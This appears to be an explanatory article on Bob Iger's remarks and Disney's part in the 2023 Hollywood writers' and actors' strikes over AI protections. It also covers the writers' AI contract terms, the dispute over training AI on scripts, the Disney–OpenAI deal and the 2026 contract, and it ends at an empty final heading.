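# Bob Iger and the 2023 WGA and SAG-AFTRA strikes over AI protections

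## What did Bob Iger say about the strikes, and was he talking about AI?

On 13 July 2023, with Hollywood's writers on strike and its actors about to join them, Bob Iger, then chief executive of Disney, told CNBC that their expectations were "just not realistic". Both groups wanted protection from AI as well as better pay from Disney and the other big studios. People kept quoting the phrase during the rest of the dispute, and at least one news report later presented it as a rejection of limits on AI.

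Iger started at the television network ABC in 1974 and joined Disney's senior management in 1996. As chief executive he bought Pixar, Marvel, Lucasfilm and 21st Century Fox, according to Disney's summary of his career. He retired at the end of 2021, and the board called him back eleven months later. He handed over to Josh D'Amaro, the head of Disney's theme parks, on 18 March 2026, according to Munis's *Today’s Bob Iger’s last day leading Disney* (2026). He stays on the board and advises the company until he retires on 31 December, according to Bloomberg's *Disney Taps Parks Chief Josh D’Amaro to Succeed Iger as CEO* (2026).

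The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of US film and television writers, was on strike from 2 May to 27 September 2023. SAG-AFTRA, a union of about 160,000 members best known for representing screen actors, was on strike from 14 July to 9 November. Both unions bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates collectively for Disney, Netflix and the other studios.

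Streaming was behind much of the anger over pay. Writers and actors receive residuals, which are payments for the reuse of finished work. Hinchliffe and Abrams (2023) explained in *Fran Drescher’s viral speech defending actors’ strike blasts Hollywood studios* that streaming had left writers and actors without meaningful residuals, even on shows that kept earning money for the companies. The two sides also could not agree on how studios might use AI to make new material from writers' work and performers' likenesses. SAG-AFTRA's negotiators feared that a studio could scan a background actor once and reuse the scan forever.

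### The CNBC interview of 13 July 2023

Iger spoke to the CNBC presenter David Faber from Sun Valley, Idaho, where the investment bank Allen & Company holds a yearly conference for media and technology executives. CNBC (2023) published an unofficial transcript. The conversation lasted about forty minutes, and only a few exchanges in the second half concern the strikes. Faber called an actors' strike "very likely", and the union announced it later that day.

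Most of the interview is about Disney's finances. Faber began by asking why Iger was staying on, and Iger answered that the company's problems were bigger than he had expected. He said the business model of traditional television was "definitely broken" and that he would consider parting with channels such as ABC. He also said Disney had made so many Marvel series that it had overstretched the people making them, so it would now make less and spend less on each production.

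Iger mentioned AI only once in the interview, while discussing streaming. He said advertising would help make Disney+ profitable, and AI would help the advertising by letting Disney match ads to individual viewers and make several versions of the same ad. He did not mention writers or actors when discussing AI.

Faber then asked Iger what he expected from the strikes. Iger called the situation "very disturbing". He said the industry was still recovering from Covid and this was "the worst time in the world" to add to its troubles. He understood why a union would try to get the most compensation it could for its members. The studios, he said, had negotiated "a very good deal" with the Directors Guild and wanted to do the same with the writers and the actors. His next remark made the news: "There's a level of expectation that they have that is just not realistic." He said the unions were adding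 to the industry's challenges in a way that was "very disruptive and dangerous".

Asked why the unions weren't being realistic, Iger first replied that he couldn't answer that question. He then repeated that he respected their right to seek as much as possible "in compensation for their people", but that they had to be realistic about "what this business can deliver". Where he was specific in these answers, he was talking about money, and he never named a proposal from either union.

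Faber's next question did mention AI. He asked what Disney would do in the meantime: "Does AI start to write a lot of scripts?" Iger replied that "it" would have a very damaging effect on the whole business. He almost certainly meant the strike, though "it" could be read as AI in print. Faber cut in with "The strike will", and Iger went on to describe harm to people in support services and to the economies of whole regions, which are effects of a shutdown. Because time was short, Faber then turned to theme parks and did not repeat the question.

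Iger gave no view on the unions' AI demands in this interview. It is unclear from the transcript whether he was avoiding the subject. He may equally have been finishing his previous thought when Faber spoke, or have taken the line about scripts as half a joke. The question was also a poor test of his view on the demands, because Faber asked whether studios would use AI to get through a strike, while the unions were asking for limits on AI in a contract.

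The reasons Iger gave were about pay, but his remark may also have been about AI. He did not say which expectations he meant, and both unions had demands about AI, so an actor could reasonably have heard him dismiss all their demands, though this is an inference from what he left out.

### What he had said about AI in May

Iger had given a fuller answer two months earlier, on Disney's 10 May earnings call, in the second week of the writers' strike. Michael Morris, an analyst at the investment firm Guggenheim, asked him about AI, both as something Disney could use and as a threat to its intellectual property.

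Iger joked that he was looking forward to AI doing earnings calls for him. More seriously, he said in Disney's *Q2 FY23 Earnings Conference Call* (2023) that AI offered "some pretty interesting opportunities". He said Disney was already starting to use it to work more efficiently, and he expected it to bring the company closer to its customers. But he also expected a lot of disruption and thought AI might prove "extremely difficult to manage", especially with intellectual property, a problem Disney's lawyers were "working overtime" on. He was "bullish" overall but declined to be more specific.

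This answer reveals more about Iger's thinking on AI than anything he said on CNBC. He spoke as a rights owner, and the danger he singled out was to Disney's property. The writers had been on strike for eight days, but he did not mention them or performers' faces and voices. He also did not say where the efficiencies would come from, which screenwriters presumably wanted to know. Writers and actors were similarly worried about losing control of their work and likenesses, but Iger did not draw the comparison.

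### The backlash, and Iger's pay

Fran Drescher, the president of SAG-AFTRA, announced the actors' strike on the day of Iger's CNBC interview. In her speech, she accused the studios of pleading poverty "while giving hundreds of millions of dollars to their CEOs", Hinchliffe and Abrams reported. On a picket line on 14 July, she called Iger's remarks "terribly repugnant and out of touch", according to *Variety*, as quoted by Uproxx. She said that if she were Disney, she would lock him behind doors and never let him talk to anybody about the strike.

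Drescher's complaint was about money and class. She said Iger had no clue what was happening to hard-working people who earned nowhere near his salary, while executives made "high seven figures, eight figures". She didn't criticize him over AI that day, although *Fran Drescher says A.I. and streaming mean ‘the jig is up’* (Furman, Fauria and Ambriz, 2023) reported that she saw AI and streaming as a threat to both actors and writers.

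The timing made the complaint about pay easy to make. Disney (2023) announced on 11 July that Iger would appear on CNBC. On 12 July the board extended his contract by two years, to the end of 2026, and Fortune (2023) reported that the news came out while he was already at Sun Valley. The interview opened with his new contract, and in it he also advised the unions to be realistic about their contracts.

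Disney's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024), a filing for shareholders, lists Iger's salary as $1 million a year. His target annual bonus was the same amount until 12 July, when the extension raised it to five times his salary. His total pay for fiscal 2023, which ended in September, was $31,587,166, so Drescher's "eight figures" was correct. About $26.1 million of this was the estimated value of shares and options, and $2.14 million was the bonus. These totals were not public in July 2023, when MickeyBlog's *Abigail Disney Criticizes Bob Iger’s Negative Strike Comments* (2023) gave a reported maximum of $27 million for the year.

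The strikes raised Disney's cash flow, one of the measures that set executives' bonuses, because a studio spends less when it stops filming. It counts in Iger's favour that, according to the filing, management itself suggested taking these savings out of the calculation, along with the benefit of some delayed tax payments. The board's pay committee did so. If it had left both in, the financial part of the formula would have paid 116% of target instead of 99%. Based on Disney's published weights, Iger would have received roughly $226,000 more.

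Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, made AI the issue. On 25 July he spoke at a SAG-AFTRA rally in Times Square, in front of a building that Disney owns, and said he had a message for Mr Iger. TheWrap's *Bryan Cranston Has a Message for Bob Iger* quotes him acknowledging that Iger looked at things "through a different lens" but asking him to listen: "we will not be having our jobs taken away and given to robots". He then spoke about the right to earn a decent living and about dignity, which he called the most important. According to SAG-AFTRA's account of the rally, all the speakers feared that studios would use AI to reuse an actor's likeness without informed consent. Cranston did not claim that Iger had said anything about AI.

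In *Bryan Cranston calls out Bob Iger at striking actors' rally*, Richwine (2023) wrote for Reuters that Iger had angered actors by calling their demands for higher pay and limits on AI "unreasonable". But the word "unreasonable" does not appear in CNBC's transcript, and Iger never refers to limits on AI in it. Most likely, the report changed "expectations" to the union's list of demands and "not realistic" to "unreasonable". Both changes are small, but a reader who knew the episode only from this report would believe that Iger had taken a position on AI, which he had not done, at least on CNBC.

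Abigail Disney, a documentary maker whose grandfather Roy O. Disney co-founded the company, criticised the remarks on Twitter the day he made them. She has campaigned for years against the gap between chief executives' pay and their workers'. By August she had an explanation for the remarks, which she gave without bringing up AI in an interview with Williams (2023), *Abigail Disney talks about getting arrested while protesting, CEO pay*. Iger was "just talking the way a CEO normally talks", she said, and in 2019 or 2020 people might not have found it remarkable. But she said he hadn't noticed that the public mood had changed during the pandemic, while his Disney shares made him richer. She thought he was "a basically decent person", but that money and power had "hijacked" his sensibilities.

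Her account fits the transcript fairly well. Iger's comments about the unions were ordinary management talk, respectful of their right to bargain and vague about their demands, and the words alone would not easily explain the reaction. By 18 August he had become "a face of the industry's well-paid, powerful executives", as Hinchliffe and Abrams put it in *Abigail Disney blames the rapid change of the pandemic* (2023).

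### The case for Iger

Iger's business really was in trouble. On the May earnings call, Christine McCarthy, then Disney's chief financial officer, reported that quarterly operating income from the company's traditional television channels had fallen by about $1 billion from a year earlier. Advertising revenue at the US channels was down 10%. Streaming, which was supposed to replace that income, was still losing money, though less than before. Disney was cutting $5.5 billion in costs and expected a charge of $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion for removing shows and films from its streaming services. Disney's *Q3 FY23 Earnings Conference Call* (2023), the transcript of the August call, shows that television's quarterly operating income was down again, by $580 million from a year earlier.

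Many writers and actors work in television and streaming, so Iger had grounds for saying this was a bad time to ask for more. He was also right that a shutdown hurts people in support services who have no say in the dispute. Richwine noted that the AMPTP said it had offered substantial increases in pay and benefits and had sent the actors a proposal on AI, so the studios had not simply refused to deal.

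The strength of the argument about losses is open to dispute. Iger told analysts in August that traditional television "remains highly profitable", and Disney's businesses together made $12.9 billion in operating income that fiscal year, much of it from theme parks. An actor could fairly say that such a company can afford better residuals. Iger could reply that profits from theme parks are no reason to overpay for television. Neither point has much to do with AI. A studio under pressure might resist limits on AI because it wants to use it to cut costs, but Iger did not make that case on CNBC or in his answer to Morris.

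His tone had changed by 9 August. In his prepared remarks on that day's call, he said that nothing was more important to Disney than its relationships with the creative community, listing actors and writers first. He expressed "deep respect and appreciation" for them, hoped for a quick solution and said he was "personally committed to working to achieve this result". He did not retract his "not realistic" comment or mention AI.

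## What part did Disney and Iger play in the studios' bargaining over AI?

Disney bargained over AI through the AMPTP, which made joint offers to each union for all the studios, so an outsider can rarely tell what Disney itself wanted. Iger joined the talks with the writers in August 2023 and took part in the meetings that led to both deals. The fullest press accounts credit him with pushing for a settlement, but they don't connect him with any particular AI term.

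### How the AMPTP bargains

The AMPTP dates from 1982. An earlier association of producers had broken up in 1975, leaving studios to negotiate alone or in small groups. Unions would win a concession from one group and then use it to press the others, which Carol Lombardini, the AMPTP's president during the strikes, calls "whipsawing" in Stanford Law School's profile *Carol Lombardini*. Disney had quit the studios' trade group for a time in the 1970s, according to LAist.

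The alliance represents more than 300 producers, but eight big companies lead its negotiations. In Iowa Public Radio's *Differences within members of striking groups are complicating the Hollywood strikes* (2023), the journalist Matt Belloni listed them as Disney, Warner Bros., Universal, Sony, Paramount, Netflix, Amazon and Apple. Antitrust law bars these rivals from colluding in the entertainment business but lets them negotiate together with unions. Their interests differ. Belloni said the streaming companies, for example, cared a great deal about keeping viewing figures private.

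Lombardini, whom Greg Hessinger has since replaced, spoke for all eight companies. Barnes and Koblin describe her in *As obscure as an extra, she has a lead role* as an employee who answered to "moguls such as Iger". She advised the companies, they decided on a strategy, and she carried it out. Jeff Ruthizer, a former labour negotiator at Disney, told Barnes and Koblin that she had to "unify the various views of the studios and get everyone to agree". An AMPTP offer therefore shows what all eight companies could accept, though any one of them may have been willing to give more or wanted to give less.

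The WGA tried to exploit those differences. In *Negotiations Update 9-8-23* (2023), its negotiators told members that the united front let "hard liners" set the course for every company. They said that on every issue, at least one executive from a traditional studio had privately told them the demand was manageable. Disney is a traditional studio, but the negotiators named nobody. In a statement issued the same day, the AMPTP (2023) said that its members were "aligned" and that any suggestion to the contrary was false. Both sides had a stake in these claims, since the WGA was openly inviting studios to break away and make separate deals.

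Outsiders sometimes attributed the AMPTP's joint positions to its well-known members. When the AMPTP published an AI offer in August, a 404 Media headline credited the concessions to Disney and Netflix, although the offer came from all the members.

### The writers' opening demands

The WGA (2023) set out both sides' positions in a table dated 1 May, the day before its strike. The union wanted to bar AI from writing or rewriting "literary material", the contract's term for scripts, treatments and other written work. It also wanted to stop studios from treating AI output as "source material", meaning existing work on which a script is based, which affects the writer's credit and pay. Finally, it wanted to bar studios from training AI on anything written under the contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA).

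The AMPTP rejected all three and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. This was slightly more than the writers got on many other demands, for which the table lists no counteroffer.

The AMPTP gave the studios' reasons in *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023), published on 4 May. It said AI raised "hard, important creative and legal questions for everyone" and needed much more discussion. It said writers wanted to use AI without losing credit, which was complicated because nobody could copyright AI material. It also argued that writers already had some protection, because the existing MBA defined a writer as a person, so AI-generated material could not earn a writing credit.

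There was some reason to wait, since ChatGPT had been public for only five months and both sides would have to live with whatever they wrote for three years. But a three-year contract with no rules on AI would also have left writers exposed while the technology improved. The definition of a writer kept software out of the credits, but a studio could still have software produce a first draft and then offer a writer the lower fee for a rewrite.

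### The dispute over scanning background actors

SAG-AFTRA's main AI demand was for informed consent and fair pay whenever a studio made a digital replica of a performer's voice or likeness, or used AI to change a performance substantially. The dispute that caught the public's attention was over the studios' counterproposal for background actors (extras).

At the press conference announcing the strike on 13 July, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the studios wanted to scan background performers for one day's pay and keep the rights forever, Next TV reported in *Hollywood Actors Strike, Say Producers Proposed Tangible Today, Super-Scary, Here-and-Now Plan*. The AMPTP called this false in its *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* (2023). It said its proposal let a company use a background actor's digital replica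 only in the film for which it had hired the actor. Any other use under the proposal required the actor's consent and a negotiated payment, subject to a minimum.

SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023) repeated the accusation four days later. It now put the pay at "half a day's labor" and said the studios wanted to use the likeness "for any purpose forever without their consent" and to train AI systems on performances without consent or pay. The studios responded again on 18 July, saying in AMPTP's *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* (2023) that they had explicitly confirmed to the union that the consent rule for later uses also covered background actors.

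These accounts contradict each other, and neither side quoted the disputed clause in them. The union's version has some weak points. The price it gave changed within days, and the detailed table attached to its 17 July message is much milder than the message. In the table, the union complains only that the studios' reply "failed to address many vital concerns" and left performers open to replacement. The AMPTP was more specific about later use, but it did not mention training in its 18 July list of protections, so it left that part of the accusation unanswered. The studios may have clarified or changed their terms after the union first objected, which would explain some of the difference between the accounts.

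None of these documents attributes the scanning proposal to Disney. SAG-AFTRA listed Disney, Netflix, Sony and others as companies that the AMPTP represented.

### The writers' talks, July to September 2023

The first executives known to have tried to restart the writers' talks came from companies other than Disney. Tony Vinciquerra of Sony, Donna Langley of Universal and Mike Hopkins of Amazon made an approach on 26 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *False starts, secret talks* (2023). Barnes and Koblin reported that Lombardini doubted the writers were ready to compromise, but that the companies told her to go ahead.

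She met the union's negotiators on 4 August. According to WGA's *Negotiations Update* (2023), she was now willing to discuss AI, but not minimum staffing or payments tied to a show's success. So the studios had dropped their refusal to negotiate on AI before Iger or any other chief executive is known to have met the writers as a group.

On 11 August, two days after Iger told investors that he was personally committed to finding a solution, the AMPTP made a 69-page offer. It included protection for writers' pay and credit when a studio gave them AI-written text to work from. The AMPTP later published a timeline of what followed:

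- 15 August: the WGA replied with a four-page document.
- 16 August: the WGA gave details of its revised AI proposal.
- 17 August: the AMPTP sent back a revised AI proposal of its own.
- 18 August: the AMPTP offered further compromises on other points.

Iger joined the talks with the writers on 22 August, along with Langley, Ted Sarandos of Netflix, David Zaslav of Warner Bros. Discovery, and Lombardini. The union told members that night in WGA's *Negotiations Update* (2023) that the writers had expected to bargain but instead got "a lecture about how good their single and only counteroffer was". Less than twenty minutes after the writers left, the AMPTP (2023) released a summary of the offer to the press. Barnes and Koblin reported that studio leaders had told Lombardini to do this to appeal directly to ordinary members, bypassing their negotiators.

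The union's account does not separate Iger's remarks from those of the others. The summary also presented the studios' terms of 11 August, so anyone using it that week to judge their position on AI was reading a proposal the studios had already revised.

Two days later, the union's negotiators wrote in WGA's *Negotiations Update 8-24-23* (2023) that they had held "real discussions" with the companies and "seen movement on their part regarding AI protections". But they said the companies still refused to limit the use of writers' work to train AI.

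In its 8 September statement, the AMPTP said the sides were "close" on AI and that it had asked the WGA to identify "any remaining holes" in its proposal but had received no response. The union may not have replied formally, but its 24 August message had already named training as one hole. "Close" was a fair description of the terms on pay and credit, but it overstated how near the sides were to agreement on AI as a whole.

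### Five days in September

By then each side was waiting for the other to move. On Sunday 10 September Chris Keyser, co-chair of the WGA's negotiating committee, called Iger. They spoke for more than an hour and agreed that it was silly to argue over whose turn it was, according to the Los Angeles Times, which relied on unnamed people close to the talks. Iger promised to spend as much time as a deal required. Keyser called Zaslav three nights later. Both calls probably helped, though TheWrap's *5 Days to End the Strike* treats the call to Zaslav as the one that eased the deadlock, while the Los Angeles Times starts with the call to Iger.

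The four executives met the writers at the AMPTP's offices on Wednesday 20 September and brought a new counterproposal. Union negotiators told TheWrap that the mood was "night and day" compared with August. TheWrap quoted an unnamed studio executive as saying that "Zaslav and Iger were the drivers" and that they were "the deal guys" who wanted both sides face to face.

That is the best evidence that Iger affected the outcome, though it comes from one anonymous executive on his own side. The same executive said Langley and Sarandos were the ones who understood how contract language worked in practice. If that is right, Iger's contribution was getting the parties to a deal, and he was less likely than either of them to have come up with the AI wording.

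The talks nearly broke down on Thursday at about 5 p.m., when the writers presented what studio insiders called a new list of demands and all four executives left the room. TheWrap's sources said the issue was protection for writers who wanted to keep honouring the actors' picket lines after their own strike ended. Looper's *The WGA Request That Made Disney's Bob Iger & More Studio Bosses*, summarising a report in *The Hollywood Reporter*, gives the same reason and says Iger was furious at a "late ask".

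The request wasn't new. On 4 August the union had told members that it would seek this right and that it had told Lombardini so. Michele Mulroney, vice president of the WGA's western branch, wouldn't confirm the subject to TheWrap but said the executives were just catching up with things the AMPTP already knew. One drawback of bargaining through a single negotiator is that Iger may really have been surprised by a request his side had heard seven weeks earlier.

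Accounts of the quarrel differ in other ways. The Los Angeles Times dates the setback to Friday and says only that the writers pressed "a few small issues". Looper says talks resumed after Keyser spoke to Iger, while TheWrap credits Lombardini and Ellen Stutzman, the WGA's chief negotiator. None of the three outlets identifies AI as the cause.

Friday was the executives' last day in the talks. The AI wording was still unfinished on Saturday, when The Daily Beast relayed reports that it was a major sticking point and that the remaining disagreement was over detailed language. The WGA brought more of its lawyers into the main negotiating area to speed up the talks. The two sides announced a deal on Sunday evening, 24 September.

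In TheWrap's *WGA's Chris Keyser and David Goodman*, Keyser said that with the executives "the AI discussions were easier compared to other stuff". He said AI took so long because the legal language was hard to write when nobody knew what the technology would do. His account suggests that by September the executives had largely accepted the principle of protecting writers. They had not accepted the ban on training that the WGA had asked for in May, and the final deal left that dispute for later.

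### The actors' talks, October and November 2023

SAG-AFTRA and the studios resumed talks on 2 October, but they broke down on 11 October. Kaur reported for Reuters that the AMPTP said it had offered the actors the same terms on general wage increases, streaming residuals and viewership bonuses that the directors and writers had ratified. Negotiations restarted on 24 October.

Iger, Sarandos, Langley and Zaslav again joined Lombardini, according to TribLive. They had a strong reason to settle because the studios wanted to save the rest of the television season and the next year's films.

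In early November the AMPTP made what it called its final offer, but AI was still unresolved. Common Dreams reported that the studios would pay to make AI likenesses of "Schedule F" performers, the better-paid actors who earn more than $32,000 per television episode or $60,000 per film. It reported that SAG-AFTRA also wanted studios to pay when they reused a scan and to get consent before using a dead actor's likeness. Much of the dispute had shifted from the lowest-paid people on set, who were the focus of the public argument in July, to the best-paid actors, whose likenesses are the most valuable to copy.

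AI seems to have occupied the executives more in the actors' talks than in the writers'. Elaine Low, interviewing Crabtree-Ireland and Fran Drescher just after the deal, said AI had seemed "like the toughest nut to crack in those last days", according to The Ankler's *Transcript*. Crabtree-Ireland replied that he had always expected it to be a sticking point. Iger was one of the four executives in those talks, so he very likely discussed replicas with the union, but the position he took on them is not on record.

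The two sides reached a tentative deal on 8 November. Fortune (2023) reported that members ratified the contract on 5 December, with 78% in favour on a turnout of just over 38%.

### What is known about Disney's own position

Reuters reported in August 2023 that Disney had set up a task force earlier that year, before the writers' strike, to study how it could use AI across its businesses. This fits what Iger had told investors in May about efficiency. The task force is weak evidence about what Disney wanted in the contracts, because a company can explore AI and still accept limits on it.

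In its 24 August message, the WGA estimated that its proposals would cost Disney $72 million a year, the most of the eight companies, though only 0.088% of Disney's annual revenue. The estimate covered the whole package, with no separate figure for AI, so it is also little help in understanding Disney's part in the bargaining over AI.

As an owner of films and scripts, Disney had good reason to stop outside AI companies from copying its work, and Keyser thought the writers and the studios were "on the same side" there. But the WGA's training demand would also have restricted what Disney could do with scripts it already owned. Disney may well have resisted the demand for that reason, though this is an inference from its interests.

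A Disney company was more directly involved in a later dispute over AI. On 26 July 2024 SAG-AFTRA began a strike against video game companies, including Disney Character Voices, which handles the voices of Disney's characters. AI was the central issue because voice and motion-capture performers feared that companies would copy their voices or movements without consent or fair pay. In March 2025 the union said the sides had agreed on pay but were still "frustratingly far apart" on AI. In May the companies dropped language that would have let them buy unlimited use of a replica, and agreed to pay for replica work at rates comparable to those for a live performance.

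The union suspended the video game strike on 11 June 2025, and 95% of those voting approved the contract in July. It requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas, and lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike. Iger was running Disney throughout. Disney was on the list of struck employers, but the game companies had also bargained as a group, so the list does not show whether Disney was among those resisting AI protections.

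## What do the writers' AI terms require?

The writers' contract lets studios use generative AI but removes most of the savings on fees from having AI write a first draft. A studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay must pay and credit that person as the first writer. The two sides never settled whether a studio may train AI on scripts. The WGA's 2026 contract keeps all the 2023 protections and adds one rule about licensing scripts to AI companies.

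### The terms agreed in September 2023

The rules are in Article 72 of the MBA, which the WGA (2023) published as part of its memorandum of agreement with the studios. The article defines generative AI as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content, and gives ChatGPT and Midjourney as examples. The definition excludes "traditional AI", such as the software behind visual effects.

Neither kind of AI is a person, so under the contract neither is a writer, and nothing that AI writes is literary material. This affects jobs as well as credits, because the 2023 deal set minimum staffing for television writers' rooms. According to the WGA, a studio must hire at least three writers for a season of up to six episodes and six for a season of 13 or more, unless one person writes the whole season. A studio presumably can't fill one of those places with AI.

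The most detailed rules apply when a studio gives a writer unpublished AI text and tells them to base a script on it. The studio must disclose that AI produced the text. It can't treat the text as "assigned material", which would lower the writer's fee, or as source material, which would affect the credit. It also can't use the text to deny the writer separated rights, such as payment for sequels.

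The union has described some of these rules more broadly than the contract does. WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA* tells members that studios must disclose AI content in "any materials given to the writer". The contract includes this duty only in its paragraph about unpublished text that a writer must use as a basis for their writing, so a studio that handed over AI-written research notes might argue that it did not have to disclose their origin. The summary also tells members that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", but the contract does not ban AI scripts. The summary warns that the contract's wording prevails if the two differ.

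A writer may use AI with the studio's consent, and the result still counts as the writer's own literary material. The studio can refuse, for example because AI might weaken its copyright, and the writer must follow its policies on matters such as privacy. A studio can't require writers to use a program like ChatGPT to write scripts, but it can require them to use other AI tools, such as a plagiarism checker.

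Each company must also meet with the union at least twice a year, if the union asks, to discuss the company's current and planned use of AI.

### What a studio pays for rewriting an AI screenplay

In one example in the contract, a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay and no other material, and asks for a rewrite. The studio must pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus an additional fee for a screenplay with no assigned material.

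WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2025) makes it possible to put figures on this. For a film costing $5 million or more, these were the minimums when the contract took effect:

| Fee | Minimum, September 2023 to May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rewrite | $42,653 |
| Screenplay based on existing material | $95,951 |
| Additional fee | $21,328 |
| Total for rewriting the AI screenplay | $117,279 |

The schedule describes the additional fee as payment for a story included in the screenplay, so matching it to the fee in the contract's example is an inference. The total, $117,279, supports this inference because it is also the schedule's minimum for an original screenplay without a treatment.

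Writer A therefore gets $74,626 more than for an ordinary rewrite, or about 2.7 times as much. If the studio then hires Writer B to rewrite Writer A's version, it can pay Writer B the ordinary rewrite minimum of $42,653. The AI draft might save time, but the studio would still owe the two writers at least $159,932 in total, the same as if Writer A had written an original screenplay without AI.

In television, too, a studio that supplies an AI-generated story and asks for a script based on it must pay the writer for both the story and the script.

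These figures are minimums, so they mainly protect writers who earn close to them. A writer who normally charges much more has to negotiate anything above the minimum, and a studio could still argue that an AI draft leaves the writer less work to do.

### What the last weeks of the strike added

Most of these protections were in the studios' offer of 11 August 2023, more than six weeks before the deal. The table compares the contract with that offer, as the AMPTP summarized it for the press.

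| Subject | Studios' offer, 11 August | Contract, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Status of AI text | Not literary material | Same |
| Pay for rewriting an AI screenplay | Fee for a screenplay with no assigned material | Same |
| Credit and separated rights | AI text can't reduce them | Same |
| Disclosure | Studio must tell the writer | Same |
| Making writers use AI | Not allowed for writing scripts | Same, but studios may require tools such as plagiarism checkers |
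| Writer's own use of AI | Not mentioned | Allowed with consent, and the result is literary material |
| Publishing AI text to avoid the rules | Not mentioned | Not allowed |
| Training AI on scripts | Not mentioned | Both sides reserve their rights |
| Meetings about AI | Not mentioned | At least twice a year, if the union asks |

The full proposal was much longer than the summary, so it may have included some of the terms marked "not mentioned". Training was almost certainly still in dispute, since the union complained about it on 24 August.

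The most important addition is probably the ban on publishing AI text to avoid the rules. The protections cover only AI text that nobody has "previously published or exploited". Without the ban, a studio could have put an AI story online, called it a published work and then hired a writer to adapt it for a lower fee.

The studios thought their August offer was already generous. They pointed out that it gave writers more protection against AI text than they had when a studio asked them to rewrite a script bought from a British writer working outside the MBA. That is a fair comparison of contract terms, but a studio has to pay the British writer, while it can generate AI drafts very cheaply. It would therefore have a much stronger incentive to use AI to turn original screenplay assignments into rewrites.

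### What the union gained, and what studios can still do

The union argues that the AI terms are a success largely by comparing them with the studios' position before the strike. The studios had then offered only annual meetings, while the final deal set binding rules on pay, credit and disclosure. The union valued the whole deal at $233 million a year, compared with $86 million for the studios' offer on 1 May and $429 million for its own demands. It gave no separate value for the AI terms.

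WGA West's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for members, calls the protections "groundbreaking" and explains that, under the main one, a company can't give a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay a rewrite fee. This is a real gain because it addresses the most obvious way a studio could use AI to cut a writer's pay.

However, the final terms give writers less protection than the union had hoped for in May. John August, a member of its negotiating committee, wrote in *My history with AI* (2023) that the proposed language would protect writers "from having AI write or rewrite us". Studios can still do this under the final contract, though it discourages them by removing the saving on fees.

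Article 72 doesn't stop a studio from generating a script and filming it without hiring a writer. The main obstacle to doing so may be copyright, which the studios had raised as a problem with AI material. A studio could also generate twenty outlines, choose one and pay a single writer the full fee to develop it. That writer would lose nothing under the contract, but other writers might have earned money developing the other outlines.

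The ban on evasion depends on the studio's purpose, which could be hard to prove, and it covers only what the studio itself publishes. If somebody else published an AI-written novel and a studio bought the film rights, the special rules for unpublished text would not apply.

Enforcement also relies on studios being honest, because a writer may not be able to tell that AI produced a draft. WGA West asks members to report any AI material they receive at work. Article 72 doesn't mention transcription, but the guild also tells members to refuse if a company wants to use AI to transcribe a pitch meeting, because a transcript would give the company written material for free.

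### The dispute over training on scripts

The union had asked for a ban on AI training, but the contract records that the law is "uncertain and rapidly developing" and that each side reserves its rights. It specifically allows the union to argue that training falls within rights that some writers keep in their scripts, while a studio can argue that it may train AI on scripts it owns. The contract doesn't require the writer's consent or any payment for training, so the union kept its legal argument but won no immediate protection.

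The union has pursued the issue outside the contract. On 11 December 2024 it wrote to the chief executives of Disney and six other companies, asking them to stop what it called AI theft of writers' work. Written By, WGA West's magazine, urged studios to "come off the sidelines" in the headline of its report on the campaign.

The union has also supported copyright owners in court. In November 2025 it joined a brief against ROSS Intelligence, which had used legal summaries from Westlaw to train a rival search tool. A US appeals court ruled in September 2026 that this was not fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission. But *The Rio Times* reported in "Where US Courts Stand on AI Training" (November 2026) that the court distinguished the tool from generative AI. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether training generative AI on scripts is fair use. In October 2026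 the union backed *The New York Times* in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI, arguing that AI developers had used union members' scripts without consent.

### Disney's agreement with OpenAI

On 11 December 2025, a year after the union's letter, Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year licensing agreement. It would let people use Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make short videos drawing on more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars. The licence did not cover actors' faces or voices. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and show some of the videos on Disney+.

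In November, before announcing the OpenAI deal, Iger told investors that AI would let Disney+ subscribers make and watch short videos. He also said that any agreement with an AI company would have to protect Disney's intellectual property. He presented the OpenAI deal as a way to extend Disney's storytelling while respecting the people who create it. These remarks were mainly about what audiences could do with AI, and they do not show how far he wanted Disney to use it in writing or making its own films.

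The WGA told members that Disney's deal with OpenAI appeared to sanction OpenAI's theft of their work, and it planned to ask Disney for more details. Disney was being paid for characters that writers had helped create, and the 2023 contract didn't clearly entitle those writers to a share.

The agreement did not last. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was shutting down Sora, and Disney's planned investment did not go ahead.

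### What changed in the 2026 contract

The writers' current contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. It keeps the terms of the 2023 contract except where the two sides agreed to change them. In Article 72, which covers AI, the memorandum published by the WGA (2026) changes only the last paragraph, so the rules on pay, credit, disclosure and writers' own use of AI still apply in late 2026.

A company must now notify the union in writing if it licenses scripts to an outside company to train AI. If the union asks, the company must also meet to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. It doesn't have to agree to a payment or obtain anyone's consent.

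The duty to notify applies only when the company receives payment and the AI system is commercially available to the public and creates new content. A studio that trained its own private model on its scripts would not have to notify the union. An agreement like the one with OpenAI would require notice only if it allowed training on scripts, which permission to generate videos of a character does not necessarily include.

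The two sides may also disagree about whether the rule covers finished films and shows. WGA West tells members that it covers licences for "the produced projects based on those scripts", but the contract refers only to "literary material". The difference could matter a great deal for video generators, because their developers may want the films more than the scripts.

The 2026 contract also introduced a higher minimum for a "page-one rewrite", in which a writer replaces all or most of an existing screenplay. For a film costing $5 million or more, it is $57,500 in the first year. The minimum for rewriting an AI screenplay is about $126,900 with that year's 1.5% increase, and the contract's wording should prevent a studio from paying less by calling the job a page-one rewrite. The new rate applies to an "assigned screenplay", and AI text still doesn't count as assigned material.

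## What do the actors' AI terms require, and how is a digital replica paid for?

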